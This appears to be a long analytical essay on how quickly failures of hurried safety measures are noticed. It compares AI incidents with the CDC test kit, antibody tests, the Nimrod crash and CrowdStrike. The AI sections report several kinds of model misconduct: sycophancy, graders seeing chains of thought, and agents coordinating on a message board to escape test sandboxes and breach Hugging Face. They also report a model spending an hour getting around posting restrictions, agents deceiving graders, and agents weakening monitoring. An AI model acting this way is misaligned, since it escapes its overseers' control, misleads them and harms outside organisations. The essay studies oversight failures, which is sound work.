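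OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users had also tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The company's safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and decided to launch the new version.

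The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now believes made the model more agreeable. The A/B test relied on the same kind of rating, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on it.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over its testers, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so an outsider can't tell how strong a warning their unease was.

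*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users soon complained about the model's fawning. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore understood the failure about three days after the rollout began, because so many people had encountered it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the fault showed up in ordinary conversation. If only one user in 10,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 50,000 complaints. Far fewer users would have encountered the fault if the model had misbehaved only when asked for help with a rare and dangerous task.

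The gap in the tests existed before the update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while", but had not yet made its research on related problems part of the launch process. Its review may therefore have been unable to catch a sycophantic model for most of a year, and nobody discovered this until a model was sycophantic enough for users to notice.

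### Chains of thought graded by accident

A developer can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave. This works best if training neither rewards nor punishes the reasoning. If a grader penalizes a model for writing out a bad plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then report fewer problems than before.

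Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had earlier found a separate error that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. That discovery did not lead Anthropic to find the larger error before it affected Mythos.

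Redwood speculates that somebody could have caught the large error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the grader received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty ones only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A reader who saw a faulty example would also have to know that graders weren't supposed to see the reasoning. Redwood suspects, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that a process to catch such faults fairly reliably would take a couple of person-weeks.

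The same post applauds OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect graded reasoning, ran it over earlier training runs, and found that some of its graders had seen the reasoning too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Knowledgeable outsiders had no way of knowing about the problem until OpenAI checked for it.

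OpenAI investigated whether the error had done any harm. When it let a grader see the reasoning, the scores didn't change measurably. Its measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, and that measure was again unaffected.

Redwood found this moderately strong evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It put the chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning power-seeking aims, or something similarly alarming, at perhaps 3%. Suppose a model mentioned such aims in 0.1% of the graded episodes and lost marks every time. That would be about 15 episodes in a million, too few to show up in either of OpenAI's measurements, but training runs are so large that the model might still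 learn to keep quiet. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by a slip, so this particular worry should be somewhat smaller than the post suggests.)

Even in that case, Redwood expects that the chain of thought would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage. However, the developer would lose an early sign that the model had bad aims. Redwood also thinks that other influences, such as training new models on the output of older ones, may affect the reasoning more than these accidents did. Its judgement depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons.

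The harm also depends on how much a company relies on its models' chains of thought. Redwood notes that Anthropic made little use of them in its case that Mythos was safe, so the error removed little support from that case. OpenAI relies on them more, since its monitor for coding agents reads them. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July breach, the agents wrote quite openly in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automatic grader. It is encouraging that models still write such things down, but this can't show what they have learned to omit.

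### Test environments that let models out

Isolated test environments have failed at several companies. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all revealed that their most advanced AI escaped testing environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next. The Times doesn't say when each escape began or how the companies found out.

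*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems at least three months later, though Anthropic's staff may have known sooner.

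This kind of failure is hard to notice in a test of hacking ability, because a test that works as intended also produces a log full of attacks. To notice it, the evaluators would have to check where the attacks were going. The organisations attacked could see only that somebody had broken in.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has published a much fuller timeline of its own agents' escape. On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents for the file in an internal service meant only to supply software packages. Other agents began leaving notes there too. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team observed both the notes and the internet access at around that time.

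Someone at the company noticed almost immediately that the isolated environment had failed, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. On 27 June, responders investigating the network scan described in the last section also learned that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. More than a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know that the board existed.

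Late on 4 July the agents were so active that the service crashed. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control, and they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and brought up a rebuilt version. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

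The crash was a visible failure, and OpenAI treated it as a security problem. Staff repaired what they had found, but they hadn't understood that agents working on separate tasks were cooperating to get out, so they had no reason to check whether the agents would start again. Repairing the visible failure gave OpenAI false assurance that the environment was sound, and the company restarted the evaluations two days after finding the compromise.

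Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was affected. The agents were still active, and on 19 July they took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert about unusual activity that day led OpenAI to investigate, and about five and a half hours later it began stopping the evaluations. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realized that the two incidents were connected.

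The length of the delay depends on when the count starts and who has to notice. An internal team saw the original escape at about the time it happened. Security responders found a serious compromise 40 days later, and OpenAI understood the larger problem after 55 days. The second escape lasted 11 days before the alert of 19 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in five days after it began, four days before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

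No chain-of-thought monitor was running on these evaluations. If OpenAI is right that its August system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, the page would have come at least nine days before the actual alert. The page alone might not have been enough, since on-call staff had let the run continue after the June alert. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule addresses that problem.

The evaluation also had a less visible fault. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. An evaluation with impossible tasks still produces a score, and its results don't distinguish those tasks from very hard ones. Agents that were stuck had looked for answers elsewhere, and after the breach OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

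OpenAI also reviewed the training of the model most responsible for the breach. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, attempts to probe its surroundings and share data with other agents had become more frequent, and some of this behaviour had earned rewards. The training records therefore contained signs of trouble before the evaluation began, but OpenAI measured these trends only after the incident.

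### A model on limited release

Evaluations also missed the behaviour of the long-running OpenAI model mentioned in the last section, but the outcome was milder. OpenAI ran its usual pre-deployment evaluations on the model, then gave staff limited, monitored access. The evaluations hadn't captured what a model might do if it kept trying for hours to get past an obstacle that had stopped earlier models.

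In one case, the model was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions, then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

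Besides pausing access and building the new monitor described in the last section, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on what had happened. It doesn't give the dates on which it noticed the problem or paused the model. A failure that a company's staff notice within hours can stay unknown to the public for months. The public heard about this one on 20 July 2026, which Transformer estimates was at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident. In the meantime, OpenAI had announced a mathematical result by the same model without mentioning its misbehaviour.

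The evaluations failed here much as they had with the sycophantic update, but OpenAI hadn't relied on them alone. Few people had access and a monitor was running, so the company learned what its tests had missed before many people depended on the model. Limited use is less likely to expose rare behaviour, because a small group will only see what happens fairly often.

### How long the failures lasted

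The table gives the time from the start of each failure, or the earliest known sign of it, to its discovery.

| Incident | Measure that failed | Earliest known date | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Pre-launch tests | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI, from early use and user feedback | 3 days |
| Graded reasoning at Anthropic | Keeping reasoning away from graders | Training of Claude Opus 4.6, or before | Anthropic, by a method Redwood doesn't describe | No dates given; three models affected |
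| Graded reasoning at OpenAI | Keeping reasoning away from graders | Training of the GPT-5.4 models, or before | OpenAI, with a purpose-built scanner | No dates given; several models affected |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | Isolated test environment | April 2026 | Anthropic; method not reported | 3 months or more until public disclosure |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | Isolated test environment | 26 May 2026 | An internal team; later, security responders after a crash | Almost none for the team; 40 days for the responders |
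| OpenAI agents reach it again after the repair | Isolated test environment | 8 July 2026 | Security staff, from an alert | 11 days |
| Long-running OpenAI model | Pre-deployment evaluations | About early May 2026 | OpenAI, from monitored internal use | No dates given; at least 10 weeks until public disclosure |

An average of these delays would mean little, because there are so few and each row depends on a company finding the failure and choosing to disclose it. The differences between them are more informative. The shortest delay with firm dates was for a fault that millions of people encountered in their daily conversations. Nobody saw the errors in training as they happened, and one lasted through the training of three models. The delays for escapes fall in between, because an agent loose on a network eventually breaks something or sets off an alarm.

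Only one row lists an automatic alert as the first sign of trouble. Bajaj calls a failure silent when no alert fires, so nearly all the others would count as silent, including the sycophantic update that users complained about within days. Under the definition used for safety measures in earlier sections, the pre-launch tests failed silently because their results looked fine, and the failure became visible once the public could use the model.

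In two of the incidents, people noticed a problem early. OpenAI's testers disliked the new GPT-4o before it launched, and an internal team saw agents leave their test environment in May. Better measurement would have helped in both cases, but so would a rule for what to do when a few people see something odd and the official results look good. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches if testers' impressions were bad, even if the metrics looked good. Since the breach, it has similarly said it will set clearer rules for when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

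AI models can also weaken monitoring systems. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its monitoring during coding work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Evidence of haste

A safety measure may fail for lack of time, money, skill or imagination. To blame haste with some confidence, we would want to know that someone proposed a check, someone else rejected it because of the schedule, and the check would have caught the failure. The Hugging Face breach comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

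Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the Times story in DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures. Two employees also told the Times that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that the company dismissed those concerns or acted on them too slowly.

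The Times saw messages in which the employees described their worries, so this part of the account doesn't rest on memory alone. The employees are anonymous, and the Times notes that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company is committed to safety, takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He said it continues to improve its security but recognises "a need to move faster", and that it has slowed some AI development. In the story, he doesn't dispute the exchange with the executives.

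The employees asked for more monitoring during tests, and monitors were missing from the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that a later version of the monitor would have raised the alarm in time. All three conditions therefore seem to hold, but the evidence for each has a weakness. The story doesn't identify which tests the employees meant. The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release date can't have put direct pressure on its testing, although another model in the same evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial. OpenAI's estimate is for a monitor that it had improved with hindsight.

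Some explanations don't involve a deadline. OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding, not on research work. It also switches off some safeguards when it tests hacking ability, because a model that refuses to attack won't show what it can do. This left the agents with fewer restraints, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching them, since a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning without intervening wouldn't lower their scores. The company also says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, and that the agents escaped through weaknesses nobody knew about. More time might not have uncovered those weaknesses.

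The restart on 7 July looks hurried, because OpenAI had discovered an administrator-level compromise only two days earlier and didn't yet understand what the agents were doing. After the September escape, by contrast, it paused work on its most capable models and expected the review to take months. OpenAI hasn't said why it restarted the evaluations so soon in July. Staff may have been under pressure to finish, or they may have believed they had fixed the problem.

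The Financial Times report on the shortened testing of OpenAI's o3 has no documented connection to any of these failures. It appeared in April 2025, the same month OpenAI released the sycophantic update, but the two concern different models, and OpenAI doesn't mention a shortage of time in its account of the update. OpenAI had run the tests it planned and heard its testers' doubts. It had no test for sycophancy, however, and had released several earlier updates without one. A company under less competitive pressure might have written that test sooner, but nobody has produced evidence that a deadline stopped OpenAI from writing it.

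Haste is also undocumented as a cause of the grading errors. One suggestive detail is that Anthropic's hurried staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software, and it is also one of the models whose reasoning the graders saw. But Anthropic's admission of haste was about the evaluation software, not the training tasks, and Redwood blames the errors on the lack of a process and unclear responsibility. A team can also neglect a check it considers unimportant even when it has plenty of time. Redwood adds that protecting the chain of thought wasn't a top priority at Anthropic, and that the company tries harder with the measures it relies on most.

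The published accounts cited above of the escapes at Anthropic, Google and Meta don't mention time pressure. For the long-running model, the evidence suggests that OpenAI did not act in haste. It started with limited access, and when the model misbehaved, it withdrew a system that its own staff were using to speed up their work. Transformer quotes an employee, known online as Roon, who thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress somewhat. OpenAI's tests had failed in this case too, but there is no sign that anyone rushed them.

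## Case histories from other fields where safety work was hurried

Outside AI, official investigators have sometimes interviewed staff and read internal emails after hurried safety work went wrong. Their reports cover the pressure on staff and the harm that followed, though some cover the pressure much better than others. Coronavirus testing in the United States is an especially useful case because two kinds of test failed in the same spring, one visibly and the other silently.

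### A test kit that reacted to water

In January 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had to develop a COVID-19 test without any samples of the virus. It gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

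The kit contained three reagents, N1, N2 and N3, each meant to react to a different piece of the virus's genetic material. A laboratory checks them with two controls. The positive control contains matching genetic material, so every reagent should react to it. The negative control is usually purified water, and if a reagent reacts to it, something is wrong with the kit.

The HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020), an investigation by the health department's lawyers, reports that staff assembled the final kits on 1 February and learned that the kits would leave the next day, before the final quality checks. State laboratories had to run the controls themselves before they could test patients. On about 8 February, CDC learned that N3 was reacting to water in several of these laboratories. The lawyers found no evidence that the fault had given any patient a wrong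 result.

*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) dates the first shipments to state laboratories to 5 February, so the problem was detected about three days later. Hardly anyone had relied on the kits by then.

The fault would have taken longer to understand if laboratories had not tested the kits on water, for which they knew the correct result in advance. The instructions counted a patient as infected only if all three reagents reacted. If one or two did, the result was inconclusive, and the laboratory had to repeat the test and then contact CDC. No laboratory reported false reactions from N2, so the faulty kits would mostly have produced inconclusive results from healthy people. Somebody would probably have spotted the pattern eventually, but any single inconclusive result might have come from a real infection.

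Lee and colleagues, who work at CDC, also explain why the agency's earlier checks missed the problem. They found that synthetic genetic material had contaminated N1, most likely while the reagents were in a laboratory for quality assessment. N3 had a separate design flaw that let parts of it stick together and give a signal with no virus present. In the reagents CDC had used to validate the test, N3 reacted falsely in only 0.5% to 2% of negative controls. At those rates, ten water samples in a row would all test negative 82% to 95% of the time. In kits from the batch CDC shipped, the rate was 97%. The false reactions became more common as the kits aged, and the early checks had used fresh reagents.

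A final quality test on 6 February did find a problem with the finished kits. KQED's *CDC Report*, an NPR story from November 2020, describes an unpublished CDC review of this test. The test suggested that the kit could fail 33% of the time, but CDC neither recalled the kits nor warned the laboratories. Officials told NPR that there had still been time to stop the shipment. This is doubtful because, according to the official dates, the first kits had left the day before, and the Inspector General also places the discovery after shipping. Even so, CDC could have warned the laboratories two days before they started to complain.

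CDC and the state laboratories both had evidence that the test kit was faulty. According to NPR, CDC had set no pass mark for the kit, so the decision fell to the head of its laboratory, who released it. The state laboratories, however, weren't allowed to test patients with a kit that had failed their checks.

Laboratories noticed that CDC's COVID-19 test kits were failing, but replacing them took about three weeks from the first complaints. CDC distributed a working version by 28 February 2020. Some state laboratories got the original kit to work and used it, but the others had to wait while the virus spread. The director of New York City's public health laboratory told NPR that it had waited another month for testing.

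Time pressure is better documented here than in any of the AI incidents. CDC staff told the Inspector General about daily pressure from every level of leadership and an understood "make it happen" attitude. The lawyers concluded that the rush to ship might have compromised the quality checks. But the Inspector General also found that the laboratory had no written procedure for developing a test kit, lacked close oversight of the work, and used about four conflicting versions of the quality control procedure. The design flaw in N3 may have been unrelated to haste.

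One risk that staff took to save time probably did no harm. A second CDC laboratory normally refused to make reagents and viral material in the same space, but it made an exception because an outside supplier would have taken too long. It used separate rooms and machines, and the lawyers thought it highly unlikely that the work there had contaminated the kits.

### Antibody tests without a compulsory check

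On 16 March the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests in the US, made it much easier to sell antibody tests. These tests check blood for signs of past infection. A manufacturer could now sell a test after validating it and notifying the FDA, without waiting for the agency to review the data.

Mintz, a law firm, reports in *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020) that the policy was widely seen as an overcorrection after the government's earlier trouble with testing, including the CDC kit. If so, the response to a visible failure helped to cause a silent one. But the FDA's own account, given by Shah and Shuren in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, is that the agency allowed more flexibility because these tests weren't meant to diagnose current infections, and early use could help show how far the virus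 had spread.

The number of antibody tests on offer rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April, according to MD+DI, a trade magazine for the medical device industry. Some worked badly, and users had little chance of telling which ones.

Suppose 1,000 people take an antibody test and 50 of them have had the virus. A test that just meets the minimum standards the FDA later set would detect 90% of past infections and correctly clear 95% of everyone else. It would give about 45 true positives and 48 false ones, or 93 in all. If a worthless test picked 93 people at random, only about five of them would have had the virus, but a city that bought either test would see the same believable total. The people tested couldn't easily check their results, because many infections cause no symptoms and diagnostic tests had been scarce.

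Buyers can tell an accurate antibody test from an inaccurate one by trying both on blood whose antibody status is already known, and some had this done. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich et al., 2021) reports that the city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests advertised as correctly clearing 97% of uninfected people, when the real figure was close to 20%. In Britain, researchers at Oxford University tested antibody kits and found that millions were unusable.

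The US government also began independent checks at the National Cancer Institute. By 4 May the institute had given the FDA results for 13 kits, and on that day the FDA tightened its policy. Manufacturers had to apply for emergency authorisation and submit their data within ten business days, and the FDA expected their tests to meet minimum standards of accuracy. The checks also found problems with a Chembio test that already had emergency authorisation, and the FDA removed it from the authorised list on 16 June.

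The FDA took 49 days to tighten the policy, whereas laboratories found the fault in the CDC kit in about three days. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for a policy and the other for a product. The FDA also had earlier warnings, including a letter from a congressional subcommittee on 9 April, 24 days after the policy began. If nobody ever checked a bad test, its faults would remain undetected. West and colleagues note that the FDA prohibited further sales of inaccurate tests but did not recall the ones already sold.

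The FDA had expected that only laboratories with the expertise to judge a test's performance would use these kits, and that they would check them. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that this safeguard "proved insufficient". Shah and Shuren note that several laboratories tested commercial kits before using them. But a laboratory or a city could skip this step and still get results, whereas the state laboratories had to verify the CDC kit first.

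Meanwhile, people relied on the results. Politicians described antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, and several governments considered "immunity passports" for people who tested positive. West and colleagues warn that a false positive could have led someone to take more risks, but they give no count of infections that resulted.

There is good evidence of haste here too, but the haste was a deliberate choice. According to MedTech Dive, the Inspector General found that the FDA made "calculated decisions" to increase the supply of tests, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in 2021 that the March 2020 policy was flawed. They had originally thought the information worth the risk, but wrote that, knowing what they knew by 2021, they would not have let companies sell these tests without a review.

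### An unfinished safety case for the Nimrod

People usually have to read a safety case closely to find what is wrong with it. The Nimrod MR2 was a British military aircraft that entered service in 1979. The defence company BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed its safety case in 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that fuel had reached a very hot part of the aircraft, in an area with no fire protection that the crew couldn't get to. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) was scathing about the safety case.

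Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces his main criticisms of BAE Systems. The company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The danger of a catastrophic fire around one of the aircraft's ducts, listed as Hazard H73, was both. (The two groups therefore overlap, so it would be wrong to add them and say that 70% of the hazards were unresolved.)

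Three organisations let the safety case through, each for a different reason. BAE Systems had done the analysis and knew which parts were unfinished, but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the ministry's project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off. The project team was both BAE's customer and a joint author of the safety case, so it was poorly placed to review it as an outsider. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent, but it was advising on someone else's analysis, and Haddon-Cave found significant failures in QinetiQ's work too. Anyone further from the work would have learned only that the Nimrod had a safety case and that an independent adviser had been involved.

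If BAE Systems had plainly told the ministry that it hadn't resolved two fifths of the hazards, the ministry could have paid for more work, restricted the aircraft's use or knowingly accepted the risk. The analysis would have been just as incomplete, but the failure would have been visible. Instead, BAE presented the work as finished, which gave the ministry false assurance.

At least 20 months passed between the handover meetings and the fire. The fire didn't immediately expose the document's faults, and Haddon-Cave's findings came out on 28 October 2009, more than three years after the crash. He judged that the accident was avoidable. A proper assessment of H73 could have helped prevent it, but only if somebody had then modified the aircraft or grounded it.

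Haddon-Cave explicitly found haste on BAE's part, writing that "work was rushed and corners were cut". But the published summary doesn't trace the rush to a particular deadline, and it also blames poor planning and management. In a passage quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, he called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". A shortage of time might explain why hazards were still open, but it doesn't excuse misleading a customer about them. In Shlegeris's terms, BAE looks more like an unreasonable developer than a reasonable one in a rush.

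The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the risk consultancy Risktec, points out that the British military had required safety cases only since 2002, so the people who wrote and read the Nimrod safety case had little experience of them.

### A security update that crashed millions of computers

CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 is the clearest visible failure of the four. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cited it as an example of severe harm without stealth. CrowdStrike sells software that watches its customers' computers for signs of attack. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can bring down the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), it sends out new detection files several times a day to keep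 up with attackers' methods.

The company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. Computers that downloaded it began to crash, so the failure was obvious to their owners. The faulty version was in circulation for 78 minutes, and only machines that downloaded it before 05:27 were at risk.

In that time the faulty file reached more than 8 million computers, or over 100,000 a minute if the downloads were spread evenly. At that rate, a team that withdrew the file within ten minutes would still have been too late for about a million computers.

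Withdrawing the file also did not fix computers that had already crashed, many of which kept restarting and crashing again. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days later. The crashes took television stations off the air, disrupted flights and led hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown*.

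A silent failure preceded the visible one. CrowdStrike's program for checking new files before release passed the faulty file. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the main cause of the crashes was a mismatch in the number of inputs that different parts of the software handled, which the check didn't catch. Staff had no reason to doubt the checker until computers crashed, so the 78 minutes don't measure how long it had been unable to catch this kind of fault.

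The case also shows a limit of the downtime formula, which counts only the protection people lose while a safeguard is out of action. CrowdStrike's customers lost protection, but the safeguard itself caused most of the damage. An AI developer could face a similar problem if it let a monitor shut down models or revoke passwords automatically, because a faulty monitor could then halt much of the company's work.

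A slower release would have helped more than faster detection. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first and waited two hours, about 80,000 would still have crashed, but the company would have had time to withhold the file from the rest.

There is little evidence that anyone was hurrying to meet a deadline. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as "part of regular operations", and the service is designed to send out files quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. The case is therefore better evidence about the limits of visibility than about haste.

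### When noticing a failure helped

| Failure | Time until people noticed | Harm they could still prevent | Harm they couldn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC test kit | About 3 days after shipping began | Wrong results for patients | About three weeks before CDC distributed a working kit |
| Antibody tests | Three to seven weeks for the policy; perhaps never for some tests | Further sales of tests found to be inaccurate | Decisions based on tests already sold |
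| Nimrod safety case | At least 20 months after the handover meetings | Nothing on that flight | 14 deaths |
| CrowdStrike update | Within 78 minutes | Crashes on computers that hadn't downloaded the file | Crashes on more than 8 million others |

How quickly people notice a failure doesn't predict how much harm it does. People noticed the CrowdStrike failure far sooner than the CDC one, but most of the damage was already done by then. The laboratories had days to act because they checked the CDC kits before using them on patients. The crew of XV230 had no such chance, because the aircraft was already on fire when the hazard became obvious.

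The two coronavirus tests are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. They were used for the same virus, in the same country and the same few months, and the one with a compulsory check failed visibly. But one agency made the CDC kit and sent it to about 110 public laboratories, while more than 160 manufacturers sold antibody tests to almost anyone. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the water control from the effect of the rule that required laboratories to act on it. CDC's result of 6 February suggests that the rule mattered a good deal, since a bad result did not stop the agency when no rule required it to stop.

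These cases can't show how often hurried safety work fails, or how often the failures are silent. They are well documented because they went badly enough that somebody investigated, and only the two testing cases have detailed public evidence of time pressure. Also, none of the measures had to catch something that could recognise a test, as some AI models can.

Hurried work that succeeds seldom leads to its own inquiry. The CDC had a replacement kit ready in about three weeks, during the same emergency, and the kit worked, but it is on record only because the first one failed.

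## How much the chance of noticing a failure should count

A rushed developer may have to choose between a monitor whose failures would be visible and an evaluation whose failures would be silent. It can't look up how often hurried measures of either kind work, so it has to guess. A simple formula can show which guesses matter most. The one below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

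Let *p* be the chance that the rushed version of a measure is defective, and *d* the chance that somebody notices the defect in time to prevent harm. *B* is the benefit if the measure works. *R*, for reliance, is the harm the developer can expect from trusting a defective measure. *C* is the loss from a failure that people notice, such as delays and staff time. *B*, *R* and *C* are in the same units.

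value = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *d*) × *R* − *p* × *d* × *C*

Suppose *B* is 10, *R* is 20 and *C* is 2. The monitor is quite likely to be defective, but its defects are easy to notice. The evaluation is half as likely to be defective, but hardly anyone would notice if it were.

| | Rushed monitor | Rushed evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance that somebody notices it in time (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
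| Expected benefit | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| Expected loss from unnoticed defects | 1.20 | 5.40 |
| Expected loss from noticed defects | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Value | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| Value if *R* were 0 | 2.92 | 6.94 |

The monitor is slightly better than the evaluation even though it is twice as likely to be defective. If the developer relied on neither measure, the evaluation would be much better. The two are equal when *R* is about 19.

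Each unit increase in *d* adds *p* × (*R* − *C*), so noticing matters more when a measure is likely to be defective and the developer relies on it heavily. If *R* is smaller than *C*, noticing a defect does more harm than it prevents. A team that never trusted a measure gains little from learning that it is broken, and still has to deal with the disruption.

The formula can also show how much likelier to be defective a visible measure could be and still match a silent one. Rearranged, it becomes

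value = *B* − *p* × (*B* + (1 − *d*) × *R* + *d* × *C*)

so two measures with the same *B* are equally valuable when *p* times the bracket is the same for both. The next table compares a measure whose defects people notice 90% of the time with one whose defects they notice 10% of the time.

| Reliance (*R*) | How many times as likely to be defective the visible measure can be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
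| 2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 |

The ratio stays below 9 however large *R* becomes, because the silent measure's defects go unnoticed nine times as often as the visible measure's. The earlier choice was between a silent measure that keeps half its value in a rush and a visible one that keeps a third. If those figures mean that the silent measure has a 1 in 2 chance of being defective and the visible one a 2 in 3 chance, the visible measure is better whenever *R* is above about 7.

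The formula treats a measure as either working or useless, but a flooded monitor still catches something. It also leaves out repairs, which makes visible failures look worse than they are, because a developer that notices a defect can often fix it and recover some of the benefit.

### How car makers score detection

Car makers and their suppliers rank possible faults using failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A 10 for detection means the team has almost no chance of catching the fault beforehand. Teams traditionally multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then worked on the faults with the highest numbers first.

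The statistician Donald Wheeler criticized this practice in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) because the scores are only rankings. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations also produce only 120 different products, so very different faults can tie. For example, a hazardous fault and a flaw in fit and finish can both score 360 if each affects one vehicle in three, and engineers have a moderately high chance of catching the first at the design stage but cannot detect the second.

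According to Quality Digest (2020), the older method already required teams to look at any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its three scores. Wheeler himself thinks scoring faults is useful before production starts, when data are unavailable. He would keep the three scores separate and sort faults by severity, then by occurrence, and use detection only to break the remaining ties.

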